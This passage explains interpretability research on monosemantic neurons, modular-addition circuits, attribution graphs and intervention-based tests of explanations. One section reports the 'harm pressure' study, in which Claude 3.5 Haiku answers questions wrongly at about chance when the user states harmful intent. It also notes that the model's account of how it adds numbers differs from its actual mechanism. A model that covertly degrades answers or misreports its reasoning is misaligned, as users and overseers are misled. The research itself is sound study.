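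Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's remaining strong activations by the parts of the model that caused them and the parts that used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and other tests measured how much a reader could do with it. One description covers a neuron that is active at the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase refers to the very rich. The results were as follows:

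- Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage or whether the passage was random text.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. This test covered only strong activations.
- Using the descriptions, the agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

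The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text rarely has anything to do with a particular neuron. Even a vague description like "money" might pass this test for the "1%" neuron. The substitution test is harder to pass, because a vague description would predict activations in the wrong places. The last result is good evidence that the descriptions are more than summaries of the passages the agents had read.

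### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The research lab Transluce returned to studying neurons before Goodfire did. In 2024, it published automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Arora and colleagues, some of whom work at Transluce, then asked whether neurons were worse than autoencoder features for explaining a particular behaviour.

The researchers used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". For each kind of unit, they kept the ones that contributed most to this preference, set the rest to their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, so neurons performed about as well as autoencoder features.

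Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse, partly because they used a feedforward block's output to the residual stream, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the sets they found were about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the non-linear step, such as a cut-off, applies to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line up features with neurons. No similar step applies to the numbers in the block's output.

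Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Transluce's description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John".

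Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They identified the contributions with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes more likely. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions, this method works mainly with single tokens and gives unclear results in early layers, so the 1% may not hold for every kind of concept or every part of a model. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's contribution means roughly the same thing in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

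Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same weakness in autoencoder features, so if it counts against features as units, it also counts against neurons. However, neurons require no second network and leave no reconstruction error. They were also about as effective as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

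### What the percentages leave out

Cammarata says his percentages depend on which activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. For example, a Titanic neuron also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a neuron has an activation of 8 in ten passages about the Titanic, 3 in 200 passages about other voyages and 1 in 500 passages about steam engines. Researchers could describe this neuron in three ways, depending on which activations they count. Someone who counts only activations above half the maximum would find only passages about the Titanic, and could call it a Titanic neuron. Someone who counts the strongest 10% would find that 61 of the 71 passages are about other voyages, and could call it a voyage neuron. Someone who adds up all the activations would find that the Titanic accounts for just 7% of the total,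 and could say that the neuron responds to three related topics.

Goodfire's evidence that weak activations matter little gives some support to counting only strong ones. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, however, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far that evidence extends. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any activations from the shared expert, a part of the model that processes every token. With that part included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping the increase in loss to 2.9% required 12% of them.

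inneratom-ai also applied this limit to 23 models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a list of 286,000 labels would not be an explanation that anyone could use. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found are not a contradiction, because those neurons only have to preserve the choice between two verb forms, not all the model's predictions. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

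Others object to how much the essay promises. *Media Monitor* relays three reactions from the MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall outlook much. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the methods probably do.

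Potts's criticism applies better to the essay than to the experiments that followed it in November. Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for how much of a model someone understands. But it does not conflict with Cammarata's 90%. A person could know 90% of the words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a conversation. The neurons of the smallest Llama 3 model form about 105 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but you can't tell from a list of neuron descriptions which ones do.

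### Two senses of "one meaning"

Part of the dispute is over what counts as one meaning. The Titanic neuron is also active in text that seems unrelated, but the next word there is often "boat". Cammarata's tool missed this because it only looked at earlier words. The activating text alone suggests that the neuron has an extra function, but the next word explains it. The "John" neuron is a clearer case, because it has two unrelated meanings when judged by the text that activates it but only one when judged by the word it adds. Researchers on both sides could agree about every activation and weight of this neuron and still disagree about whether it is polysemantic.

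Neurons meet the standard more easily when judged by what they add, because a neuron's outgoing weights are fixed and its contribution varies only in sign and size. The Fellows study's substantial finding is that these weights rarely combine two unrelated concepts. The right standard depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John" can use the neuron as it is, but it would not work as an alarm for conversations about password cracking, because people asking about the Gospels would also set it off.

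The dispute also involves factual questions. Experiments on training could settle whether neurons combine concepts arbitrarily or through related steps. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much information exists only in combinations of neurons. Such combinations can exist even when a high percentage of poles have a single meaning. In the triangle example, the first neuron is positive only for A, and the second is positive only for B and negative only for C. Three of the four poles have a single meaning, even though the network stores three features in two neurons. The fourth pole, the negative side of the first neuron, is active for both B and C, and only the second neuron's activation shows which is present.

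## How concepts combine into a mechanism

A list of active features, even with perfect labels, does not explain how a model got from the prompt to its answer. Suppose a researcher finds features for Dallas, Texas and Austin in a model completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model may have worked out the state first and then the capital. Or it may have learned in training that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital", with the Texas feature active only because Texas is often mentioned alongside Dallas. The same features are active in both cases, but the Texas feature affects the Austin feature only in the first.

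To settle such questions, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of internal parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the usual definition, "a subgraph of model components and interactions that supports a specific computation". The idea predates the term, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* connects it to 1990s research that extracted finite state automata (lists of states, with rules for moving between them) from an earlier kind of network.

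The two-neuron network that computes a distance is a circuit too. If its output subtracted the second activation instead of adding it, both neurons would keep their labels, but the network would compute *x* − *y*. Labelling the variables is therefore a separate job from finding the algorithm that links them.

### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly the whole algorithm that a small network had learned. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, so totals start again from 0 at 113, much as hours start again after 12. It is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began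 to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

The network represents numbers as positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. Adding 9 and 5 means turning the hand 270° for the 9 and another 150° for the 5. The total of 420° is one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2, the right answer modulo 12.

The network can't simply add the angles, because it doesn't store them. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. To get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, it uses two standard identities:

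cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 2 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer. If an answer's angle is *C*, its score is

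cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

On the 12-hour clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 positions on a single circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids near ties by using five circles. Moving from one number to the next takes a step of 14 positions on one circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the other four. The right answer scores 1 on each circle, so if the circles count equally, its total is 5, while an answer that is off by one gets about −2.

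Nanda and colleagues first noticed this structure in the weights. Only six of 56 possible step sizes, or frequencies, appeared noticeably in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of those. The researchers then looked for the identities themselves and found, for each of the five frequencies, directions in the neuron activations that closely matched cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*). These formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

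The strongest evidence came from experiments that removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was not part of the mechanism. When the researchers removed the ten directions that connect the neurons to the answer (a cosine and a sine for each frequency), the network did worse than random guessing.

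Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain the sudden improvement. The researchers tracked the clock's formation by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The clock developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance jumped later, when a training rule that shrinks weights removed the memorised answers. The accuracy curve alone would have suggested that the network learned addition all at once.

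### The same answers from a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, the researchers kept the attention shares the same for every input. Both networks learned to add perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer used the clock, which requires multiplying a cosine from one number by a cosine from the other. It could use attention to do this multiplication, but the second network, with its attention shares fixed, needed another method.

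The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the same direction but further out, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is directly opposite, at 1 o'clock. These pairs all add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints fall on the line through 1 and 7. Every other total has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the lines cut the circle into slices.

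Its weakness is pairs that lie opposite each other. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross. The algorithm's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

pizza score = |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

| Pair that adds up to 2 | Distance of midpoint from centre | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
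|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This weakness doesn't show in the network's answers because the network uses several circles, and a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the single-circle scores, and the clock formula accounted for 75%.

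Both networks would have looked the same to a probe for circles or a test of their sums. To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers used the fact that the two predict different scores for the same correct answer. They also compared how a score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The pizza algorithm predicts the same response for both numbers, while the clock generally does not. The similarity between the two responses averaged 99% in the network with fixed attention shares and 33% in the ordinary one. When the researchers gradually reduced how much the attention shares could vary, training switched fairly sharply from producing clocks to producing pizzas.

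Most of the networks may use neither. Only 34% of one-layer networks with perfect accuracy placed the numbers on clean circles, and 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Others placed them on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind such networks. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because two algorithms can share an outline but differ in their steps. How much detail matters depends on the question. For example, predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

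Researchers can also miss a simple algorithm by looking for the wrong variables. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to an analysis suited to addition, not multiplication. Multiplication becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by these exponents left only a few frequencies and showed that the network was another clock. The clock also appears outside transformers trained on number tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a model that does modular addition with images.

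### Attribution graphs

In all these cases, the researchers chose a task with a known mathematical structure and trained a network to do nothing else. A commercial language model has learned a great many tasks, and nobody has a list of the algorithms to look for. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how its models produce individual answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

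The method starts by building a replacement model, which uses features in place of neurons. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the original model's feedforward blocks with only a few features active at a time. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it imitates what the blocks compute and each feature can contribute to many layers. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on a typical token.

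The replacement is only a rough copy: in tests on a smaller model, its most probable next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, copy its attention shares into the replacement, and add error terms equal to the difference between the real and reconstructed activations. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make the outputs match however poor the features were.

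Once the attention shares are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows each active feature as a node and each contribution as an arrow. Error terms are nodes too, but they have no incoming arrows, so any path traced back to one stops there.

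Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows between nodes. A program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, through all paths, and deletes the weakest. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then groups nodes that play the same role. For example, in a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D.

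### From Dallas to Austin

For the sentence about Dallas, Haiku correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas group and the capital group both feed into features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" without going through Texas, so both explanations at the start of this section are partly right.

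Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features, then tested the graph on Haiku itself, because a graph describes the replacement model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

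The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers identified the features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap should have made no difference if the Texas features played no part in the answer. The result doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed much stronger activations, which may mean those places fit the circuit less naturally.

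### Two routes to 95

Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku works on the size of the answer and its last digit along parallel paths. One path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (When Haiku explains its working, it describes carrying the 1 instead.)

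The last-digit path depends on features that act like entries in a memorised addition table. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature took the two numbers directly as inputs and had to be active for every pair that adds up to 5. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to be above the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so their combined total would be the same. At least one of them would therefore also be above the threshold, and the feature would be active for a wrong sum. The model avoids this error by detecting particular pairs first and combining the results afterwards.

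Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the size path largely intact and changed the answer to 98. This is consistent with the model now adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The interventions therefore support the two paths well but leave the exact arithmetic inside them less certain.

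The addition-table feature was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. A label based only on explicit sums would have been correct but would have missed this use.

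Ameisen and colleagues compare their graph with research by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found evidence of clock-like addition in language models. They think their own features may be coarse and fine versions of that method, but acknowledge that some of the less important ones could be artefacts. The replacement model may not divide up a computation in the simplest way.

These are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That success rate is enough to show that such mechanisms exist in a commercial model, but too low to rely on when a particular answer needs explaining.

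### Why Haiku gave wrong answers to harmful questions

Attribution graphs often fail because they treat the attention shares as fixed. If a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and 1945 is option B, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after "(B)". It doesn't explain why the model drew on that position rather than the one after "(A)", even though that selection determines the answer.

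*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a way to fill this gap. An attention head's score for a position is the product of a query and a key. Each is roughly a weighted sum of features, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features, one from the position the head is updating and one from the position it may draw on. A positive term makes the head more likely to draw on that position, and a negative term makes it less likely.

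Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied this idea to a case where the model withholds what it has learned. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each, and paired every question with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Without the statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly. With them, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers call this effect harm pressure, and considered three explanations:

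- The harmful context makes the model treat the wrong option as the true one.
- The model picks out the correct option as usual, but a later layer reverses the choice.
- Something prevents the model from picking out the correct option in the first place.

Haiku has a feature that is active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Under harm pressure, this feature was weaker, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The model therefore still distinguished the true answer in most cases, so the first explanation does not hold in general.

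Normally, certain attention heads attend mostly to the correct option and carry its letter to the answer position. They do this because features that signal the need for an answer interact positively with the feature for a correct option. But the heads often attended more to the wrong option. If a later layer had reversed the choice, they would still have attended more to the correct one, so the reversal explanation fails too.

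The interference came from a feature the researchers named "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature interacted strongly with features that detect harmful phrases, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Its interaction with the feature for a correct option was negligible, although one might expect it to work against that feature.

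This can change an answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the normal interactions give the correct option a score of 4 and the wrong one a score of 1. Softmax then gives the correct option 95% of the attention the two options share. If the correct option contains a harmful phrase, the interaction with "refuse and redirect" might subtract 3.5 from its score. The scores become 0.5 and 1, the correct option's share falls to 38%, and the head carries forward more information from the wrong one.

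Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored Haiku's accuracy to 93%. This shows that the feature matters but not how, since weakening refusal could raise accuracy in many ways. The researchers then suppressed the feature only where some of the heads in the middle layers compute their queries, and got the same result. This is much better evidence that the feature affects accuracy through attention.

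Another experiment fits the account less neatly. When the researchers increased the harm-detection feature on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81%. This could work because, in the invented example, subtracting 3.5 from both scores restores the original gap of 3. By the same arithmetic, reducing the feature on the correct option should also have helped, but it did not consistently do so. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm with many features across many layers, so that suppressing one is not enough. Some of the error terms also interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers have not worked out.

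The heads draw less on an option associated with harm, and with two options this often leaves the wrong one. No step in the mechanism selects a wrong answer in order to mislead the user, which makes deliberate deception a less likely explanation. The account is too incomplete to rule it out, however. The base model, before its training as an assistant, answered all the questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

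### Circuit methods in 2026

Tracing a circuit used to require hours of grouping features by hand, and much of the progress in 2026 has been in automating that work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to group the features. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts that, like the one about Dallas, require such a step to reach a capital. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs of completions to Wikipedia text, and a second language model flagged those worth a person's attention. The 97% figure applies only to the prompts where the researchers knew which step to look for, and there is no such answer key for the Wikipedia graphs.

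*ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, from tracing to written descriptions, using neurons and the tracing method of Arora and colleagues. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes beyond text and traces how models answer questions about images. Each graph takes about 20 minutes on one high-end processor. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators.

*ADAG* and *DifFRACT* still treat the attention shares as fixed, so they would have missed the main step in the harm-pressure study. The research group OpenMOSS has addressed this with "complete replacement models", which substitute interpretable units for attention as well as for the feedforward blocks. These cover more of the computation than the original method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers them for Qwen3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion weights and is far smaller than the models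 whose answers people most need to explain.

Other gaps remain even when a method covers attention. A graph normally shows only active features, but sometimes an inactive one matters more. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about an unfamiliar person, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and finding them could mean searching millions of inactive features. Replacement models also leave error terms. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Graphs built from neurons avoid error terms, but they can be longer and harder to follow.

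The labels can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active on the word "green" and promoted words for green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature belonged to a circuit for colour codes in computer programs, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green. The two features differed in which later features they connected to. In ten similar puzzles, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked look-alike features by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also given those connections.

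The largest difference from the modular addition network is scope. The clock explains all 12,769 sums, while an attribution graph explains one token of one answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, so a circuit traced for one of these prompts would not fully apply to the others. The weights between features are the same across prompts, and for two-digit addition they formed a readable network. Elsewhere they are mostly hard to interpret, partly because many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together.

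## How to test whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model does internally. A feature's label or a circuit's apparent algorithm can seem sensible without describing what the model uses, so researchers need tests that a false explanation would fail.

A test of an explanation needs to check its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. A description of the clock algorithm would be behaviourally faithful to a network that uses the pizza algorithm, since both add correctly, but its steps would be wrong.

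The two-neuron network that computes a distance has the same problem. Here are two accounts of it:

- *Account A*: *h*₁ holds how far *x* exceeds *y*, *h*₂ holds how far *y* exceeds *x*, and the output adds them.
- *Account B*: *h*₁ only records whether *x* is larger, which fixes the order of subtraction. If *x* is larger, the network computes *x* − *y*, and otherwise *y* − *x*.

Both accounts give the right distance for every pair of numbers, so no list of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. This network is small enough that anyone can see from the formulas that B is wrong. A language model is too large to check that way, so researchers have to test an explanation by changing something inside the model.

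### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is a definition of what it takes for a simple model to be true of a network. A researcher pairs each variable in the simple model with some part of the network. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same result as making the matching change in the network. In symbols, for any two inputs *b* and *s*,

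network(*b*, with *h* set to its value for *s*) = simple model(*b*, with *v* set to its value for *s*)

where *h* is the activation and *v* is the variable paired with it. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and the share of pairs for which the two sides agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the definition as a common language for most of the field's methods, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. For large networks, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, the realistic aim is an approximate match.

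Most tests of an explanation use ablation or activation patching. Ablation overwrites an activation with something uninformative, such as zero or its average value. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, then lets the second run continue as usual.

| Change to *h*₁ | A predicts | B predicts | Network's output | *h*₁ and *h*₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
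| Set it to 0 for the input (9, 2) | 0 | −7 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Copy it from (9, 2) into (3, 5) | 9 | −2 | 9 | 7 and 2 |
| Copy it from (9, 2) into (6, 5) | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 and 0 |

In the second row, the researcher first runs the network on (9, 2), where *h*₁ is 7. The researcher then runs it on (3, 5), where *h*₁ is normally 0 and *h*₂ is 2, and patches in the 7 to replace the 0. If A is right, the output should be 7 + 2 = 9. If B is right, the 7 means only that *x* is larger, so the output should be 3 − 5 = −2. The network outputs 9, which matches A.

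The ablation in the first row also refutes B, but only because the accounts predict exact numbers. A researcher who noticed only that deleting *h*₁ makes the answer for (9, 2) wrong would have learned that the neuron matters, which both accounts already imply.

Ablation can also mislead when two parts of a network do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting either copy to zero changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. A circuit with either copy alone therefore reproduces the network's output perfectly, and preferring the simpler circuit can't decide between the two because they are equally simple. Patching shows that both circuits are incomplete. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets the first copy to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit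 with only the second copy predicts 0. Only a circuit with both copies correctly predicts the result of every such patch. Language models also have redundant parts, and researchers have ablated parts they had identified as important and seen no change in behaviour.

### States that never occur

The second row of the table is open to an objection. On real inputs, at least one of the two neurons is always at 0, so the network never has activations of 7 and 2 together. The patch showed what the network does in a state that no real input produces, but the accounts are supposed to explain what it does with real inputs.

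*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 5 around zero. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both on its edge. Patching the second value of (0, 5) into (5, 0) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neuron axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common intervention methods and found that all three pushed activations away from their natural distribution.

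A state like this can activate parts of the network that real inputs never do. Suppose the inputs range from 0 to 10, and the two-neuron network has an extra neuron that computes max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 10) and subtracts the result from the output. No distance exceeds 10, so the extra neuron outputs 0 on every real input, and account A is true of all of them. But copying *h*₁ = 9 from (9, 0) into (2, 8) raises the total to 15. The extra neuron then subtracts 5, so the output is 10 instead of 15, and the researcher wrongly rejects A. A pathway that real inputs never activate could also produce the number that a false account predicts, leading the researcher to accept that account.

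One reply is to choose patches that lead to natural states, as in the third row of the table. The resulting activations, 7 and 0, are the ones the network has for (9, 2), and nothing later in the network depends on the original inputs. Account B still fails, predicting 1 when the output is 7, so the case against it doesn't depend on the impossible state.

Another reply is that the impossible state is sometimes the right test. On account C, the output is the larger of *h*₁ and *h*₂. No natural state can separate C from A, because one neuron is always at 0, which makes the sum equal to the larger number. The patch into (3, 5) does separate them, since C predicts 7 and A predicts 9. This difference matters for finding out which operation the network performs, but not for predicting its answers. Grant and colleagues likewise conclude that the harm from unnatural states depends on the claim being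 tested, and that some unnatural changes are harmless because later layers ignore them. Banning unnatural states would also make the network with two copies impossible to analyse, since its copies always agree on real inputs.

Patches can succeed for the wrong reason, and experiments can measure how often. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behavior on those prompts. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions, such as ones meant to make a model continue "The king from Paris said that" with "she". They switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far patched activations were from natural ones did worse than chance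 at picking out the false successes.

Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially vulnerable. For example, in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their usual ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful interventions on a verb-agreement task relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information. Their check is much less reliable at detecting unnatural combinations of neuron values when each value is within its usual range, so the true rates could be higher.

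### Several explanations can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass these tests. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accepting either.

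Méloux and colleagues first deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and tested whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700.

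There are so many explanations partly because XOR is such a simple task. The two-neuron network also computes XOR if its inputs are limited to 0 and 1. With those inputs, "how far *x* exceeds *y*" and "whether *x* exceeds *y*" are the same number, so no experiment could determine which of them *h*₁ represents. The third row of the table was informative only because *x* could exceed *y* by different amounts. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, but they also have far more places where an algorithm could appear to be.

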